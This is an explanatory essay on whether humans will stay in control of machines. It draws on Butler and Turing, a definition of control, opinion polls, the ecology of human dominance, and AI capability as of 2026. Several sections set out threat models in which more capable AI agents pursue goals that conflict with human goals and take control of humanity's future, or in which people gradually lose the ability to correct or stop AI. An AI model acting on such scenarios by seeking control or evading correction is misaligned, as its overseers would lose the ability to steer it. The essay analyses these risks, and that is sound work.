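# Will Human Dominance over Machines Last? What the Belief Rests On

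## What is the belief that humans are on top and in charge of their machines?

Human dominance means that humans are the species whose choices most affect the others. People decide which forests stay standing and which animals live on farms, and no other animal makes such decisions about people. Most people also grow up with machines, from kettles to aircraft, that do roughly what their users want. These two experiences lead to a belief that humans are on top, that they are in charge of their machines, and that both will remain true. Writers have questioned this belief since at least the 1860s, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made their question a practical one.

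### Two claims in one belief

The belief is that humans are the dominant species and that they control their machines, so that machines do what people want. People usually attribute human dominance to intelligence. Control here means the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including through machines.

Being on top and being in charge can each hold without the other, though people tend to treat them as one thing. A patient knows far less medicine than her surgeon and still decides whether the operation goes ahead. A government can outrank everyone else in its country and still fail for years to bring prices down. So if machines came to think better than people, people would not necessarily have lost control of them. Whether greater ability brings control in practice, as it did between humans and gorillas, needs separate evidence.

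Three terms recur throughout the debate. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Alignment is the degree to which a system, whether an AI or an institution, does what people want. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* traces the idea back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would by definition be better at thinking than humans, but the definition does not settle whether humans would still control it.

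Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, or no longer steer the outcomes they care about. It could happen if AI systems seize power, or through gradual disempowerment, in which human influence shrinks in small steps as AI replaces people.

### Butler's successors and Turing's pig

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". The letter applied the theory of evolution, which Charles Darwin had published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler traced all machines back to the lever and used the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* to show how quickly machines had developed compared with plants and animals. In his view, usefulness to people played the same role for machines that natural selection played for living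 things. People kept making machines stronger and better at regulating themselves, and Butler thought this self-regulation would one day be to machines what intellect is to humans.

From this he concluded that humans would become the inferior race, and would stand to machines as the horse and the dog stand to humans. He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed and repair them and to build new ones, at least until machines could reproduce without help.

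Butler ends his letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. If people found this impossible, he wrote, that "at once proves that the mischief is already done". The letter is satire, but it contains a serious test of control. On Butler's view, a person is in charge of a machine only while giving it up remains a real option. In his account, machines also need people as much as people need them.

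A sceptic could argue from Butler's own premise that if people select machines for their usefulness, selection ought to produce obedient machines, however capable they become. Butler's reply would have been that people also find it useful for machines to act without supervision, so the same selection favours independence as well as obedience. He did not show which pressure would be stronger.

Nearly ninety years later, the British mathematician Alan Turing examined the reasons people give for thinking that none of this can happen. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and then answered a series of objections. One, which Turing called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, was that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so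 we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He said that few people put it so openly, but he thought the feeling affected most people who considered the matter. They would like Man to be shown to be necessarily superior, "for then there is no danger of him losing ...". He suspected that the feeling was strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking most. He thought the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

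That diagnosis explains why people might want the belief to be true, but a comforting idea can also be correct. Turing gave a stronger reason for doubt elsewhere in the same paper. He observed that a person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds each one good for a single narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. The long record of machines doing as they are told is weak evidence for the same reason, because it comes almost entirely from machines that could do very little else.

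Ada Lovelace made a classic statement of the claim about control in 1843, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what his instructions would lead to. His answer shows that a machine can follow its instructions exactly without doing what its owner wanted, though it does not show that a machine could have a will of its own.

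Turing (1951) described a scenario in which humans remain in charge of their machines but are no longer on top. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio lecture broadcast on 15 May and again on 3 July, he asked listeners to suppose that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

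Turing then compared machines with pigs and rats, which could in theory also overtake humans in intelligence. He said nobody worries about this because people have lived beside these animals for a very long time without seeing them grow much cleverer, and any change would take millions of years. He expected the danger from machines, if it came at all, within a thousand years. The comparison shows that people's sense of security rests on how slowly their competitors improve.

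Turing went further in his other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), given on *The '51 Society*, a radio discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. He argued that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them "to take control" at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Historians disagree about how seriously he meant this. Some hear polite humour, and others hear satire of intellectuals who feared for their position. Taken as an argument, the talk is incomplete. Turing gave reasons why machines would become more capable than people, but none why more capable machines would seek control or manage to get it, and he did not return to the power switch.

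### What it takes to be in control

Neither Butler nor Turing explained what control consists of. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most later writing on AI doesn't either, and that researchers and governments warn about losing control without first defining it. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably, where a goal is a state of the world that somebody wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. Someone who plans to win the lottery without cheating is not in control of their finances, because the plan cannot work reliably.

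The definition is based on results, while other accounts are based on power over some object. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a splendid harvest but cannot cook and so stays hungry. They distinguish the party that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a country, from the system it uses to reach that goal. Being in control then has four requirements, which their example of home heating illustrates well. Suppose a woman wants her living room at 20°C all winter and has a thermostat and a boiler to keep it there.

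To control the temperature, a tenant must first be able to set the goal and to reset it when circumstances change, such as when she goes away or the price of gas doubles. If her landlord has locked the dial at 20°C, the landlord controls the temperature, even if the heating runs perfectly and the room is comfortable.

The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with 20°C, switches the boiler on or off, and then measures again to check the effect. A fault at any point breaks the loop. If the sensor sits above a radiator, its reading will be too high, and the thermostat will follow its rule correctly but switch the boiler off while the room is still cold.

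Even a well-designed feedback loop fails without enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the room. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. A boiler only strong enough for mild weather will fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year will fail however powerful the boiler is. Only capacity the system will actually use counts, so a strong boiler on a setting that never lets it run at full power is effectively a weak one.

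Finally, when a system has several parts, their smaller goals must fit the larger one. Suppose the householder adds a device that saves money by turning the boiler off every evening. Each part does its job, but the room is cold. The problem gets worse when the parts are people with goals of their own. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that cannot control each truck directly, so it uses rules and bonuses to bring its drivers' goals roughly into line with its own.

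If an AI agent runs the same house, with permission to buy energy, change the schedule and book repairs, the householder may have a warmer room for less money. Whether she is still in control depends on the same four things: whether she can change the instructions and have the change take effect, whether anyone still checks the temperature independently of the agent, whether the arrangement can cope with an unusual winter, and whether the agent's working targets match what she cares about. These don't depend on whether she is cleverer than the agent.

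Control therefore always belongs to someone and applies at some level, so the tenant with the locked dial has lost control of the temperature but can still decide to move out. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals flooded with fake submissions. No AI system runs the court or the journal, but each has become worse at achieving its purpose. On this view, AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control, whereas most definitions in the field concern people failing to constrain an AI system.

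Chin and colleagues define loss of control broadly, and they accept that in this sense it has existed for a long time. The term covers both a swamped journal and the end of human self-government, so it will mislead unless the speaker adds how bad the loss is and whether people can reverse it. Some social theorists object that nobody ever controls a complicated society and that outsiders can at most disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that steering a system towards a goal with fair success still differs from failing to, whatever name we give the difference. That reply seems right, and it is enough here because the question is whether people will continue to be able to steer.

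### Who holds the belief now?

Most Americans say it is at least somewhat likely that humans will lose control of AI. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025 how likely various predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". Sixty-three percent said it was very or somewhat likely that AI would become so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore", and 37% said it was unlikely.

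The same list included the prediction that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 61% thought that likely too. At least 24% of the sample must have thought both predictions likely, and so expected humans to stay more intelligent than AI but lose control of it anyway. That position is coherent, as the heating example suggests, but the overlap may come more from loose answering than from reflection. In the same list, 64% also thought it likely that AI would manage any intellectual task a human can. People working down a list of predictions may call most of them likely, so the result is better evidence of unsettled opinion than of a considered forecast.

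A Russian survey came closer to asking about control on its own. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), the polling company Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online, between 3 and 6 November 2026, whether fears of AI development escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Some 59% chose definitely or rather justified, and 31% chose exaggerated. The fears were considered justified by 68% of those over 60 and 49% of those under 30.

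Americans disagree about whether humans rank above AI even now. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 US adult citizens between 16 and 20 July 2026, 33% thought AI was better at thinking than the average person, 29% thought it was worse and 25% saw no difference. Respondents favoured AI on factual questions, by 44% to 18%, and people on creative ones, by 37% to 25%. Gallup (2026) describes Americans as increasingly inclined to see AI as comparable to people, though not better.

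Most other polls measure worry rather than expectation, and people can worry about things they do not expect. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) comes closest to the language of dominance. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, the firm asked 1,509 US adults how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans", and 69% were at least somewhat concerned, though only 41% were very or extremely so. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat from AI to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 US adults conducted between 16 and 18 September 2026. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely.

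Many people who worry about AI evidently still think that humans control it and can keep control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People would have little reason to ask this of the government unless they thought it possible.

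People seem calmer about AI when they use it than when they answer pollsters. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and that most were also open to letting it help with day-to-day tasks. In the Yahoo/YouGov sample, 85% of chatbot users had found chatbots helpful. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 found that 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally.

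People can sincerely worry about losing control of AI and still use chatbots, because they benefit today and one person's refusal would not change what happens to humanity. Everyday use is therefore weak evidence of anyone's long-range forecast. It is better evidence of a working assumption that the user can check the machine and take the task back. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found some evidence of this assumption in March, when it asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted an AI and a human together. So only a minority tell pollsters they believe human control will last, though the belief is very common in practice.

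### The seven supports

People who expect humans to stay in charge can appeal to seven conditions. Each is a support, in the sense that the belief becomes harder to defend if the condition stops holding. After the natural history of human dominance, the argument tests them in this order:

1. Humans are the most capable beings on Earth, so nothing else is in a position to take charge.
2. Machines have no aims of their own, so they have no reason to work against the people who use them.
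3. People can stop a machine that misbehaves, as Turing imagined when he spoke of turning off the power.
4. People watch what machines do and will notice mistakes in time to correct them.
5. Society cannot run without people, so whoever or whatever holds power has to take their wishes into account.
6. Law and ownership keep people in charge, because every machine belongs to somebody who answers for it.
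7. People will not choose to give control up, even to machines that would make better decisions.

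## What put humans above other animals?

The belief in human dominance starts from a comparison with other animals. By ecologists' measure, humans are much nearer the bottom of the food chain than the top, although people often sum up the comparison by saying that humans are at the top.

### Humans in the food chain

The measure is the trophic level, which reflects how many steps separate an animal from the plants at the base of its food supply. Plants and phytoplankton (microscopic algae that drift in water) have a trophic level of 1. To find an animal's level, ecologists average the levels of everything it eats, weighting each food by quantity, and add one:

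trophic level = 1 + Σ(quantity of each food × its trophic level) ÷ total quantity of food

Cows eat only plants, so their trophic level is 2. An animal that ate half plants and half beef would have a level of 1 + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.5. Apex predators such as polar bears and killer whales have levels of up to 5.5.

Bonhommeau, Dubroca and colleagues (2013), in *Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level*, were the first to calculate the human trophic level, using United Nations figures on the food supply of 176 countries from 1961 to 2009. The global median in 2009 was 2.21, about the same as for a pig or an anchovy. Burundi, where the diet was almost 97% plants, had a level of 2.04, and Iceland, where people ate about as much meat and fish as plants, had 2.57. The data include food that people threw away, but no plausible correction would bring even Iceland's level close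 to a killer whale's.

Roopnarine (2014), in *Humans are apex predators*, objected that diet is a poor measure of humans' effect on an ecosystem, especially at sea, where fishing fleets catch many species high in the food chain. Nieblas, Bonhommeau and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to Roopnarine*, answered that the dispute depends on how "apex predator" is defined. If it means an animal that nothing else hunts, humans qualify whatever they eat. Ecologists more often mean a species that occupies the top levels of the food chain and keeps its ecosystem healthy, and humans don't meet that definition because they eat more plants than meat. They accept that humans have enormous effects on ecosystems but attribute these to human numbers, consumption, pollution and changes in land use.

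Human ancestors may once have been closer to the top of the food chain than people are today. In *The evolution of the human trophic level during the Pleistocene*, Ben-Dor and colleagues (2021) combined 25 kinds of evidence, from genetics and physiology to archaeology, on diet between about 2.6 million and 11,700 years ago. They concluded that the human lineage became highly carnivorous, peaking in *Homo erectus*, and that this trend began to reverse in the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, with the reversal culminating in farming.

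Other researchers dispute parts of this history. *No sustained increase in zooarchaeological evidence for carnivory* (2022) analyzed sites across eastern Africa and found no lasting rise in the relative amount of evidence for meat-eating after *Homo erectus* appeared. Diets also varied from place to place. *Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food* describes hunter-gatherers at Taforalt in Morocco who ate a great deal of plant food before farming began. But if Ben-Dor and colleagues are right, humans were moving down the food chain while they spread across the planet, so human dominance cannot consist of diet.

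### What humans do to other species

Killing rates are better evidence of dominance than diet. In *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015) collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that predators kill each year. Humans killed adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators. The gap was largest at sea, where fishing removes about 14% of adult fish by weight each year, according to Science News' *Seeing humans as superpredators*. On land, hunters took about 6% of adult grazing mammals, roughly the same as wild carnivores did. Humans also kill large carnivores at nine times the rate that other predators do, according to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015), a summary by the research team's own institution.

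These multiples compare humans with other predator species one at a time, as Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators* points out. If ten species each take 2% of a fish stock in a year, together they take 20%, which is more than a fishery taking 14%, although the fishery's rate is seven times that of any one of them. So the figures show that fishing takes a far larger share than the typical predator species does, but not that humans kill more fish than all natural predators combined. According to the same critique, the species that feed most heavily on a particular prey often take more of it than people do.

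Humans also use far more species than other predators do. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, examined records for 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people kill or capture 14,663 of them, or 31%. Humans used between 5 and 300 times as many vertebrate species as each of 19 other predators did over the same geographic ranges. This definition of predation is broad and includes catching live animals for the pet trade. People eat only about 55% of the species they take. Among the land species they take, 74% supply the pet trade and 39% supply food.

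The same pattern holds for plants. Bonhommeau and colleagues cite estimates that humans appropriate about a quarter of the world's yearly plant growth, and that food production accounts for only 35–40% of that. Although people and cows have similar trophic levels, people decide how many cows there are. Human dominance therefore consists of deciding what happens to other species and their habitats, often for reasons unrelated to food.

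Dominance of this kind doesn't guarantee control over the results. In the records that Darimont and colleagues examined, human use threatens 39% of the species that people use. A fishing industry, for example, can have enough power over a fish stock to destroy it, even though the industry depends on that stock.

### Why humans and not chimpanzees?

Most people would say that humans are cleverer. The evolutionary theorists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker have developed this answer in detail. In their account, other animals rely on mental mechanisms specialised for particular problems, while humans can also reason about cause and effect and so improvise tools, traps and poisons in places their ancestors never saw. People then learn these inventions from one another, so each person doesn't have to reinvent them.

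If humans simply had more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at every kind of mental task. To check this, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same large set of tests to many chimpanzees and orangutans and to two-and-a-half-year-old children, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as judging quantities, and others the social world, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but children did better than both apes on the social ones.

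The result suggests that humans start with a particular talent for learning from other people and gain much of their later skill with objects through it. Individual reasoning may still be important. Two-year-olds have many years of development ahead, and some of the adult advantage in physical reasoning could come from a brain that matures slowly rather than from teaching.

Adults stranded in unfamiliar places provide a harder test of the theory. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the North West Passage with two ships, a select crew and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had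 lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the island in 1903, spent two winters there and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. His whole crew survived.

Franklin's men had the same brains as the Netsilik, but they lacked techniques that no one could work out in the two years or so they had. Just to hunt seals, they needed a harpoon with a detachable head, a way to find breathing holes under the snow and a way to detect a seal in the dark. The Netsilik detected seals by laying a piece of down over the hole and waiting for it to move. Boyd and colleagues use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and techniques built up over generations beyond what any one person could invent.

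The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence than the Franklin expedition, whose men were sick and perhaps poisoned. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the community had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows, and its numbers fell. Its members had lived in the Arctic all their lives and remembered these tools, but they could not reinvent them. Around 1862 Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew.

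Cumulative culture helps a population only if people improve the stock of knowledge as well as copy it. Copying saves people the trouble of working things out, so it spreads. As it spreads, people increasingly copy others who were also copying, and when conditions change, more of what they pick up is out of date. In models described by Boyd and colleagues, copying spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the population ends up no better adapted than if nobody copied. People can improve the stock of knowledge by copying selectively, learning from whoever is most successful, or making small changes to what they inherit.

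The kayak keel developed in this way, without anyone designing it. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, wanted to keep his kayak steady while he aimed a gun, so he fixed a plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, but their versions were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates worked there, and hunters improved them over the next fifty years.

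The main disagreement between the two theories is whether people understand why their techniques work. If people develop techniques through individual reasoning, somebody should usually know the reason and pass it on. Boyd and colleagues point to women in Fiji who avoid certain fish while pregnant. Those species tend to carry toxins, so the taboo protects them, but the women give quite different explanations for it. Cases like this show that useful practices can persist without people understanding them, though not that people invent most of them that way. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success.

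A third explanation is large-scale cooperation. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that cumulative culture grew out of the way hunter-gatherers live. Foragers share camps with non-relatives, divide up work and move often between camps, so an idea from one group can reach many others. On this view, social life allowed accurate teaching and the combining of ideas to evolve. The loss of technology in isolated populations fits the argument, since a small group has fewer people to remember each skill. However, much of the evidence comes from recent foragers, whose societies may differ from those of early humans.

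Other researchers emphasise tools and energy. Fire gave early humans a source of energy outside their own bodies, and *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey* argues that they first used it to keep meat from spoiling and to protect it from other animals, rather than to cook. Fossil fuels later allowed humans, a land species, to become highly efficient predators on the open ocean. Energy use explains the scale of modern dominance well. Darimont and colleagues cite a worldwide analysis which found that today's subsistence peoples hunt 504 vertebrate species, about 3% of the number that humanity as a whole exploits. But people need shared knowledge to build an engine and large-scale cooperation to fuel it, so energy increases the other advantages but cannot replace them.

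The evidence best supports the view that individual intelligence was necessary for humans to dominate other animals, but that cumulative culture and cooperation explain most of that dominance. Whether machines could share these advantages therefore depends partly on how well they learn from people and from each other.

### A recent and conditional position

For most of the human lineage's history, large carnivores ate its members. Rice University's *Rice anthropologist among first to use AI to uncover new clues* describes how researchers in 2025 trained image-recognition models to tell apart the tooth marks of different predators. The models identified leopard tooth marks on fossils of *Homo habilis*, an early human species that lived in Tanzania about two million years ago. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* reports tooth marks on a human thigh bone from Morocco that is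 only about 500,000 years old. Marks on a single bone may come from a scavenger, so they don't prove a kill, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that humans secured a place at the top of the food chain early.

Humans spread across the planet late in their history. According to Boyd and colleagues, modern humans left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago and reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. By 5,000 years ago they lived in almost every land habitat except Antarctica and some Pacific islands, a wider range than that of any other land vertebrate. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so the species spent most of its existence in Africa with roughly the same brain and without this dominance.

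Human dominance also depends on people continuing to pass on what they know. It belongs to large, connected populations rather than individuals, since a person alone in a forest without tools has no advantage over a leopard. The Polar Inuit lost some of their control over their surroundings within a generation, though no rival species was involved.

### Does intelligence help a species survive?

Dominance may not last even if intelligence produced it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence, meaning flexible problem-solving across many domains, is a good long-term strategy for a species. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years with little change in form, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Mass extinctions have not spared clever animals either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors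 tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Brains in several mammal groups grew larger only afterwards, as mammals moved into habitats the dinosaurs left empty.

Klotz then argues that intelligence creates dangers. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. No other species has produced comparable threats to its own existence. Klotz considers this problem structural, because the understanding that lets a species change its surroundings also lets it damage them in ways it cannot predict.

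Parts of this argument are weak. Horseshoe crabs are a whole group of related species, while *Homo sapiens* is one, so comparing their ages favours the crabs. Klotz acknowledges that the comparison is also biased because the ancient lineages we can observe are the ones that happened to survive. We also have only one species with human-level general intelligence to judge by, and it is still alive.

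The best reply, and the objection Klotz calls most compelling, is that intelligence can prevent extinction. A sufficiently capable species might deflect an asteroid, which no horseshoe crab can do. Klotz answers that no species has yet done so, and that humans seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to manage them. Klotz's own evidence gives the reply some support. The trait that best predicts which groups survive mass extinctions is a wide geographic range, and cumulative culture has given humans the widest range of any land vertebrate. A wide range protects a species well against a local disaster such as a drought or a volcanic eruption, but much less against a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could reach people wherever they live.

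## Would a more capable machine end up in charge?

The first of the seven supports is human superiority in capability. Several writers on AI see this superiority as a reason to worry. They argue that if capability put humans in control of other species, more capable machines could end up in control of humans.

### The argument from species

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. According to the You On AI Field Guide's entry *Stuart Russell*, the ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged about ten million years ago, the human branch became more intelligent, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans decide. Gorillas are still much stronger than people, but their strength does not help them. Russell asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines, according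 to The Next Web.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, uses chickens for the comparison. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when "you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". Neither gorillas nor chickens have any say in how people affect them, but gorillas suffer largely as a side effect, when people clear forest for other purposes, while chickens live as they do because people have a use for them.

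The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control what happens to other species because they are more capable than those species.
2. AI systems may become more capable than humans in the same respects.
3. Whatever gave humans control over other species would also give more capable AI systems control over humans.
4. So control may pass from humans to AI systems.

People seldom state the third premise, and most of the serious objections concern it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In it, artificial general intelligences (AGIs), or AIs with roughly human abilities across the board, would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but finds it a useful prompt for intuition.

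The AI researcher Richard Ngo worked out a longer version, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo claims that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that four things will happen. People will build AI much more intelligent than themselves. This AI will consist of autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. Those goals will conflict with human goals. And AI of this kind will gain control of humanity's future. Because all four must hold, their chances multiply:

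chance that control passes this way = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. Ngo ranks the steps instead of putting numbers on them. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo is most confident that people will build AI much more intelligent than humans, and next most confident that misaligned agents of that kind would gain control. Ngo is less sure that the AI's goals would conflict with human ones, and least sure that it would pursue large-scale goals. Ngo also accepts that human success took "our relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. Whether machines would have a similar drive is discussed under the second support.

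### Which human advantages could machines have?

The abilities AI would have to surpass depend on why humans came to dominate. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), credits intelligence with everything that civilisation has to offer. If individual intelligence were the whole explanation, a machine would have to out-think people one by one. But cumulative culture and cooperation seem to explain most of human dominance, and on that view a population of machines would need to take in a large stock of knowledge, add to it and work together. No single machine would have to be a genius, just as no single Netsilik hunter invented everything needed to catch a seal. So the argument that more capable machines would end up in charge still applies if humans don't dominate simply by being cleverer, and the conditions may be easier for machines to meet.

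A language model starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated because it learns from a large share of what they have written down. Hinton said in 2025 that a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 had thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. Language models miss what people teach by demonstration and never put into words.

Machines also have the advantage that they can be copied. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, but a developer that has trained a model can start another copy with the same skills whenever it has a computer free. Human skills can also disappear when the people who have them die, as happened when the Polar Inuit lost the kayak, while a model's skills remain in its saved file even if the running copies are lost.

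Machines can also share what they learn more directly than people can. Hinton explains that when one person tells another something, the listener's brain adjusts the strengths of its connections according to how surprising the words are. It adjusts them a lot after "fish and cucumber" and hardly at all after "fish and chips". People pass on knowledge slowly this way. Copies of a digital network all have the same connections, so a developer can give every copy what one of them has learned by copying the changed strengths. Hinton began to worry about AI after realising that digital intelligence has an advantage over the biological kind. Ngo likewise expects replication and cultural learning among AI systems to matter as AI moves from human level to superintelligence.

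However, copying alone does not produce cumulative culture, because somebody also has to improve the knowledge. A thousand copies of one model will also tend to have the same blind spots, whereas foragers from different camps bring different ideas. Developers do run AI agents in teams that divide up work, but adding agents helps much less if none of them can produce anything new.

If energy and tools explain human dominance, machines are further behind than they would be under the other explanations, because they run on electricity and chips that people still supply. This dependence bears on the fifth support.

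### What AI could do by late 2026

AI can now produce new knowledge, at least in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A computer checked every step of the proof. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions Alpöge's work on the generalised form of the hypothesis, along with AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow.

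Hinton explained in May 2026 why AI was likely to surpass humans early in mathematics. He said that in a closed system such as mathematics, an AI can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). The Go program AlphaGo overtook human experts in a similar way, once it began to generate its own training data.

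Hinton had acknowledged a year earlier that training on human data might keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans, but by 2026 he thought language models could get past this limit. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has found a mistake it can learn from without new data. This would remove some errors, but a set of beliefs can be consistent and still false. In medicine or politics, a model would have to test its conclusions against the world, which is slower and more expensive than checking a proof.

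The best models also still fail at things that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions in families of four, choosing ones that are simple to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success over repeated tries and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

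Small error rates matter for control because steering anything large takes many steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete four steps without a mistake about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), but fifty steps only about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). This assumes that nobody catches the mistakes. People make mistakes too, and they manage long projects by checking one another's work. AI agents can do the same as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

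*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, tested eight models three times each on 2,876 questions. For 461 questions (16%), no model gave a correct answer in any run. The researchers then added OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed a rival model at perceiving colours.

On some visual tasks, though, machines appear to do at least as well as people. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial reasoning, including questions about which objects are closer or further to the left. People answered 87.2% of these correctly and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. The gap was wider on questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects count as near, where the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative.

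Progress in mathematics is good evidence for the premise that AI may exceed human capabilities, but weaker evidence that it will exceed the human capabilities that bring control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, made this distinction while the Riemann hypothesis was still open. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion, *Ngo’s view on alignment difficulty*, he said he was fairly comfortable with a machine proving the hypothesis "before the world ends", but less so with one able to design nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build. He thought these were different orders of problem, and that only the second offered a route to decisive influence over the world. The proof therefore neither refutes him nor shows that his fears are about to come true.

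### Capability without power

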